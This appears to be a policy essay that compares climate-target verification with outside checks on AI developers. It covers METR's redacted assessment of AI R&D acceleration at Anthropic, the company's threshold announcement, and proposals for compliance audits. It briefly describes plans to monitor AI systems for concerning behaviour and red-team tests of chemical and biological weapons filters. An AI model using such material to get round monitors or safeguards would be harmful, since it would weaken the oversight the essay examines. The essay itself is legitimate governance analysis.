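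The SBTi assessed companies' climate targets but did not check whether companies met them. Under the two state laws, AI developers set their own commitments but face penalties for breaking them. This resembles the imaginary "audited pledge", in which a company sets itself an easy target and then faces penalties for missing it, except that neither law requires routine inspections. An attorney general who wants to bring a case therefore depends largely on the developer's filings and whistleblowers' reports.

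### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. Because it was not paid, METR avoided one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat, whose income came from the plants they inspected.

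Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. According to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it covered measurements from model training, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR was like a verifier who sees a factory's meter readings and can question the engineers but doesn't install a second meter.

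Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. The main measurement they could publish was that scores on a combined index of many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about the method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

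METR's staff also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but found no consensus among Anthropic's staff on AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR measured the acceleration against a period of Anthropic's recent history that included some relatively slow progress, which could make the later increase look larger. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier progress. An acceleration of about two on METR's measure is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic was near the threshold, but doesn't prove that it had reached it.

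### A number just below two

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second document, about Anthropic's earlier public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

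Anthropic's public statement was true because 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true at 1.2, and a reader of the public report could not have told which figure was correct. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Whether a company makes 99% or 100% of its promised emissions cut hardly matters to the atmosphere, but an equally small difference matters much more at a safety threshold, because crossing the threshold changes the developer's duties.

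METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. As Zinner notes, METR was expressing uncertainty more than making an accusation, because most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

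Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the prospectus for its planned share sale. In an amendment of 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next amendment, on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

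### What Anthropic kept from publication

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk and had the right to tell readers where a redaction affected a finding. It used that right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

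The missing material includes the forecasts for future models and, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's reasons for thinking that AI now drives most of the acceleration. Readers would need these most to test Anthropic's later decision, which rested on expectations and depends on AI being a substantial cause of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Her personal view, based on the public version and the policy text, was that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

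Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since the threshold exists because rapid acceleration is dangerous. The redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter to the committee's chair on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

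Even so, METR's terms had improved within a few weeks. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

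### Did METR judge adequacy or adherence?

METR did not examine whether a doubling was the right threshold. Someone who thinks a 50% acceleration is already dangerous will find no evidence in its November assessment that Anthropic's threshold is too high or too low.

METR (2026) did come close to this question earlier in the year, when it reviewed the February risk report. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration that might come before AI could automate research completely, which was a criticism of what the company was watching for. METR agreed in the same review that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it, partly because of a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". In these reviews, METR uses "adequacy of information" to mean whether the evidence supports the developer's claims,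 not whether a threshold is strict enough.

The November work is more relevant to adherence, because a developer can't keep a conditional promise without recognizing when the condition applies. METR tested that step, but it published its reviews five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so METR could not have checked whether Anthropic then did what the policy calls for.

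Under its policy, Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and for concerning behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An outside checker would have to distinguish these recommendations from the company's own plans, since Anthropic could carry out all its plans without following the recommendations. In the November filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

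METR may be able to check this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

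*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. It cites social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, a shared workplace, and METR's small size, and argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The November reviews are some evidence of METR's independence, since METR contradicted the public account of a company it depends on for access. But they don't show that METR has authority over Anthropic. METR could publish that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a line, but it couldn't require the company to do anything about it, and Anthropic decided what supporting evidence the public would see.

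### Proposals for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose a more systematic check, the third-party compliance review, in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a developer follows its safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the developer implements it are good enough for the risks. A developer with a very lax threshold could easily pass a compliance review.

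They expect such reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming, and because staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't told their managers. This evidence comes from auditing in other industries. The dangers they list include leaks of sensitive information, cost, self-censorship by employees, and a false sense of security if the reviewer makes a mistake.

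The options for outside review range widely in rigor. In the least demanding, an accounting firm compares the company's public documents and organization charts with its framework, and the company can then announce that a review took place without saying what the reviewer found. That announcement would be about as poor a guide to whether the company follows its framework as the SBTi's logo is to whether a company's emissions are falling.

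In the most demanding version, an accounting firm and subject experts first turn the framework into a list of specific controls. A promise to "secure model weights", the files that contain a trained model, might become a rule about who can copy them, with a log that the reviewer can sample. The reviewer examines technical systems as well as paperwork and publishes a summary. The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, so a bad finding would have an immediate consequence, which METR's reviews lack. Homewood and colleagues, who include a METR researcher, name METR as a possible reviewer.

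Even this version takes place only every 12 months. The paper also considers reviews triggered by particular events. These suit a safety threshold better, because a developer could agree to a review whenever it decides that a model has reached or come close to a threshold. This still relies on the developer to notice the event. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) goes further with four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

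### What a check at the end of a period would miss

An emissions target has a number and an end date, so a verifier can check afterwards whether it was met. A safety threshold has no end date, and the duty it creates may apply soon or never.

Suppose a developer promises to secure the computers that hold any model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model reaches that level in March, but the developer doesn't finish the security work until October. A reviewer in December will find every safeguard in place, and will miss the seven-month breach unless they ask when the model reached the threshold. Security auditors look for this kind of lapse in a Type 2 report. If someone copied the model in May, neither the October safeguards nor a better score the following year would get the copy back.

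Cutting emissions late also does lasting harm, but a verifier can add up the extra tonnes, and a scheme could make the company compensate for them.

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed earlier. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the earlier period. The disclosure counts in favor of self-reporting, but it also shows that a safeguard can fail for most of a year without the people responsible for it knowing. An assessment every five years would be even less likely to catch such a failure in time.

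A developer can also keep its promise without acting, if none of its models reaches the threshold. Under most frameworks, this is the case most of the time. To confirm it, a reviewer has to test the developer's models, including unreleased ones, and show that none has reached the threshold. Brinsa points out that a company can already be using a model internally to help build its successor while outsiders still judge progress by the last release. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

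Anthropic's decision to count expected acceleration allows it to act earlier, which is safer. Test results show a faster pace only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waited for them would act late. But the decision also makes checking harder, because no one can yet know whether an expectation is correct. In ISO's terms, a reviewer could validate the expectation as plausible but could not verify it, and even validating it would require the forecasts that Anthropic withheld.

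### Where the comparison still holds

Some safety commitments closely resemble climate targets, such as the dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 the company promised that by 1 January 2027 its internal testers would be at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September.

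That is a stated result, a deadline and a self-assessment, much as in the SBTi's End-of-cycle Assessment. An outside practitioner could repeat the comparison at the end, and little would be lost by waiting until then. Unlike many companies with 2020 climate targets, Anthropic also keeps the original wording of finished and modified goals on a public page, so readers can compare the promise with the claimed result.

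A company that expects to miss its climate target can withdraw before anyone assesses it, as Air New Zealand did, and an AI developer can similarly move a threshold it expects to cross. Such a revision may be an honest improvement, because developers learn which measurements work, and METR itself had criticized the way Anthropic assessed automated research in February. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons. But the law doesn't let outsiders block the change, whereas a company in the SBTi's scheme would need approval to lower its target.
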